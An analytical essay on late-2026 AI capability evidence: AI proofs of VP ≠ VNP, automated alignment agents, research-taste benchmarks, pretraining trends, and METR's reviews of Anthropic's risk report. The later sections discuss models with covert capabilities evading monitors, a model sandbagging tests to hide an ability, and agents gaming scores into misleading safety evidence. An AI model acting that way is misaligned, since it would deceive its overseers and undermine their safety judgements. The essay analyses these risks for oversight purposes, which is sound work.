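Experts have compared the proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979, with the methods they already had, which makes it easier to see which of its ideas are old and which are new. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both are sums of products that take one number from each row and each column. The only difference is that half of the determinant's products have a minus sign.

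A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut, so a computer can work it out in a few thousand steps. No similar shortcut is known for the permanent, and the best methods take roughly 2ⁿ steps for an n-by-n grid, or about a million when n is 20. Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using additions and multiplications could compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n.

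*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the results of two proofs, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, both published on 23 November 2026. Anthropic's model proved that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. This equals n raised to the power c × (log n)^(1/3). The exponent eventually exceeds any fixed number as n grows, which is what Valiant's conjecture requires. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds are well below the 2ⁿ steps of the best known method.

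People seem to have contributed little to Anthropic's claimed proof that VP ≠ VNP. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 70-page paper credits only Claude, and that Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. Claude also wrote a version of about 73,000 lines in the proof-checking language Lean.

In a first impression a day after the release, the complexity theorist Aaronson said that both proofs contain a "highly nontrivial" step that compresses or shortens something, and finish with diagonalization, "the oldest trick in the book". Georg Cantor used diagonalization in the nineteenth century to show that no list can contain every real number. He constructed a number that differs from the first entry in its first digit, the second entry in its second digit, and so on.

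So the end of the argument is very old, and any novelty is mostly in the compression that makes the old trick work. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that Ketan Mulmuley created to attack a closely related question. The models took a more direct route than the one specialists had mapped out.

Other researchers were more impressed by the novelty. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, relays comments *New Scientist* collected. Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the work went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had, though it remains to be seen how widely the new tools apply. Varun Kanade of Oxford said the more famous P versus NP question would still need new methods.

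Two companies' models produced partly similar proofs within hours of each other. If the proofs were independent, the main idea may have been within reach of any system that had absorbed the relevant mathematics well enough and could try enough combinations. Yet human specialists had known the same mathematics for years without finding the idea. They may have had too little time to explore unpromising combinations, or the idea may have required an insight that they missed. The finished proofs don't show which explanation is right, because they omit the failed attempts.

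Some other results are harder to attribute to absorbed opinion. Aaronson mentions that models from both companies had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain puzzles take to solve. A system that only repeated what experts believe would probably not have done this. Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues used GPT-6.2 Astra to find a faster method for a classic problem, connecting all the points of a network with links of the lowest total weight. They write that AI generated the main ideas entirely, with "minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they checked and then simplified the argument.

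Progress on the permanent was also quick. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson describes an earlier AI result that especially excited him, a proof that computing the permanent of an n × n grid of numbers takes at least about n² log log n steps. That is barely more than the n² numbers in the grid. The November bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n as n grows.

By the definition used for people, these models have fluid ability, at least in mathematics, because they solved problems for which stored knowledge gave no ready answer. They have also absorbed far more technique than any one mathematician, and it is hard to tell from a finished proof how much each strength contributed. Models may still work mostly by recombining what they have absorbed, but that no longer implies that they can't solve hard open problems.

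### Running experiments and judging ideas

In AI safety research, models have performed very differently on work that a computer can score than on work that depends on judgement.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten kinds of model misbehavior to mitigate, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent proposed training methods and data, trained a small open model, checked the model's scores on safety benchmarks and tried again. It also had to preserve the model's general capability.

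The agents found improvements for all ten failures. According to Anthropic, their best methods also worked on benchmarks the researchers had withheld, in long simulated conversations with a hostile user, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results make it unlikely that the agents had only learned to exploit the scoring. For deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while ideas from experienced human researchers closed 20 per cent.

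The comparison favours the agents in one respect, because it compares the average of their best ideas, selected after repeated testing, with the average human idea. Suppose the agents' and people's ideas were equally good, with results spread evenly between closing 0 and 40 per cent of the gap. The average idea would close 20 per cent, but the best of ten would close about 36 per cent on average. Selection could therefore explain part of the agents' lead. The experiment doesn't establish that the agents' first ideas were better than people's, but it does show that a system may not need very good ideas if it can test them easily.

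Testing can be cheap. In an earlier study by Anthropic, nine agents working in parallel spent a total of 800 hours on a method for training a model without correct labels, at about $22 per agent-hour. They recovered 97 per cent of the performance that correct labels would have provided.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models choose between research projects without trying them first. It gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with experts' labels. People agree with the labels an estimated 77 per cent of the time, so there is room for reasonable disagreement, but the best model agreed only 60 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent.

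Even those 10 points are uncertain. A score of 60 per cent means about 55 of the 92 pairs, and someone who tossed a coin for each pair would get at least that many right about 4 per cent of the time. The best of several coin-tossers would do so more often. In November 2026 Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models, as reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one below it. With so few pairs, this doesn't show that models have become worse at judging research, but there is no sign that they improved during months when they became far better at mathematics.

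Models are doing well on problems that nobody had solved, but badly at research taste, which people learn mostly through experience. At first sight, the "mostly crystallized" hypothesis would suggest nearly the opposite. But its more specific claim, that models improve where data is easy to get, fits both results. It also fits Mythos 5.2's trouble with judging new ideas in biology.

The gap is itself a safety problem if developers hand research over to AI. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents could produce catastrophically misleading evidence that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the research. This could happen, for example, if a system is excellent at raising a score but poor at judging whether the score means anything.

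### Whether AI has sped up pretraining

OpenAI's perplexity figures might reflect research done by AI on a much larger scale. If models had begun to do much of the research at OpenAI, progress in pretraining should have accelerated. Cotra and Denain date the acceleration to February 2026. Before then, the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards it fell by 0.156 a year. If the logarithms are natural, the annual fall in perplexity went from about 2 per cent to 14 per cent.

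gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply the accumulated improvements and a large stock of computing power in a few quick steps. On this account, people did the research and the sharp bend in the graph is OpenAI catching up. gw considers this the explanation that any other has to beat, and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out.

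The bend might also come partly from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not account for a change of tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model could improve while its perplexity per token stayed the same. This would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text.

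OpenAI's statements fit gw's account better than the alternative. Pachocki writes that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that it hadn't already done so when he wrote.

Whether AI will be able to speed up pretraining progress depends on what kind of research is required. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models, combining public training data and published model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the tests were easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. If the finding holds for large models, much of the progress comes from collecting and filtering text and measuring the result. Agents are already good at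 this kind of work, which needs few deep ideas.

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's perplexity figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Hendrycks and colleagues found a large gain in reasoning between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If the perplexity figures are right, reasoning can improve a great deal while the underlying text predictor hardly changes.

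Pretraining has sped up since then, but the usual capability indexes have not broken their trend in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR researchers that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. For example, an older model might score 40 without extended reasoning and 75 with it, and a newer one might score 55 and 80. The score without reasoning would rise by 15 points, but an index based on the score with reasoning would rise by only 5.

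*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the related point that loss, another way of expressing perplexity, doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss a good predictor of a model's strength straight after pretraining. It can't predict what the model will be able to do once its developer has trained it to solve problems.

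METR has other evidence on AI research, though much of it is secret. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, and Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret that evidence.

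### Low risk because of limited capability

METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

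A limit on capability protects people only while it lasts, so it matters which limit their safety depends on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, broadly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. This is a narrower limit than a general lack of knowledge or intelligence. A model that can break a signature scheme has plenty of technical ability, but it may be unable to carry out a long plan while hiding it from the people and software monitoring it.

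This limit may not last if it depends on fluid ability, as the earlier argument about scheming suggests. OpenAI's researchers found that better pretraining reduces how much a model needs to write down. If that also holds for Anthropic's models, ordinary improvements in pretraining will weaken the limit.

Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. The jump in exploit development shows that a sudden change is possible, at least in a related skill. Anthropic detected that jump with tests on which the model was trying to succeed. A model hiding an ability would have a reason to do badly on such tests, so a low score would be less reassuring.

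METR's review is also limited as evidence because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing from the review. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the report's public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

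### Missing failures and missing successes

Companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones they fail to solve. If one system solves four famous problems out of ten and another solves four out of a thousand, their announcements may look the same. Yet the first would be a reliable researcher, while the second would succeed only occasionally, after a great deal of computing. In a rare exception, the news site that carried 张's article reported in August that Anthropic had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. By November, Anthropic's model had proved a more general version.

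A low success rate is much less reassuring in computer security, where trying again takes little time or money, than in laboratory work. A system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts could still be a capable attacker, but it would be nearly useless for developing a biological weapon.

Achievements are also more likely to become known when they are easy to check. Lean can confirm a proof and a crash can confirm a software flaw, but a good idea in biology may look like a bad one until someone does the experiment. The contrast between mathematics and biology may therefore arise partly because people can verify results in mathematics more quickly. But developers also use automatic checks to train their models, so models probably are better at mathematics and at finding software flaws. We can't tell from published successes how much each effect contributes.

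Outsiders also don't know what was in the models' training data. The compression step in the VP ≠ VNP proofs could have a precursor in an obscure paper, and even the developer might not recognise it. A company could provide much better evidence by naming a set of open problems in advance, fixing the model's training data cutoff, and publishing every attempt. It could also repeat the exercise with a model trained without the most relevant papers, to see how much the results depend on knowledge of existing techniques.

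Companies also keep some successes private, especially where publication would help attackers, so the public record probably understates what models can already do in cryptography. Birch notes that cryptography was missing from a list of 376 mathematical papers that OpenAI released in the autumn. On 2 December 2026, American security agencies said that AI companies had told them of findings that affect "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not name the algorithms and saw no immediate and widespread threat (Stone 2026, *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*).
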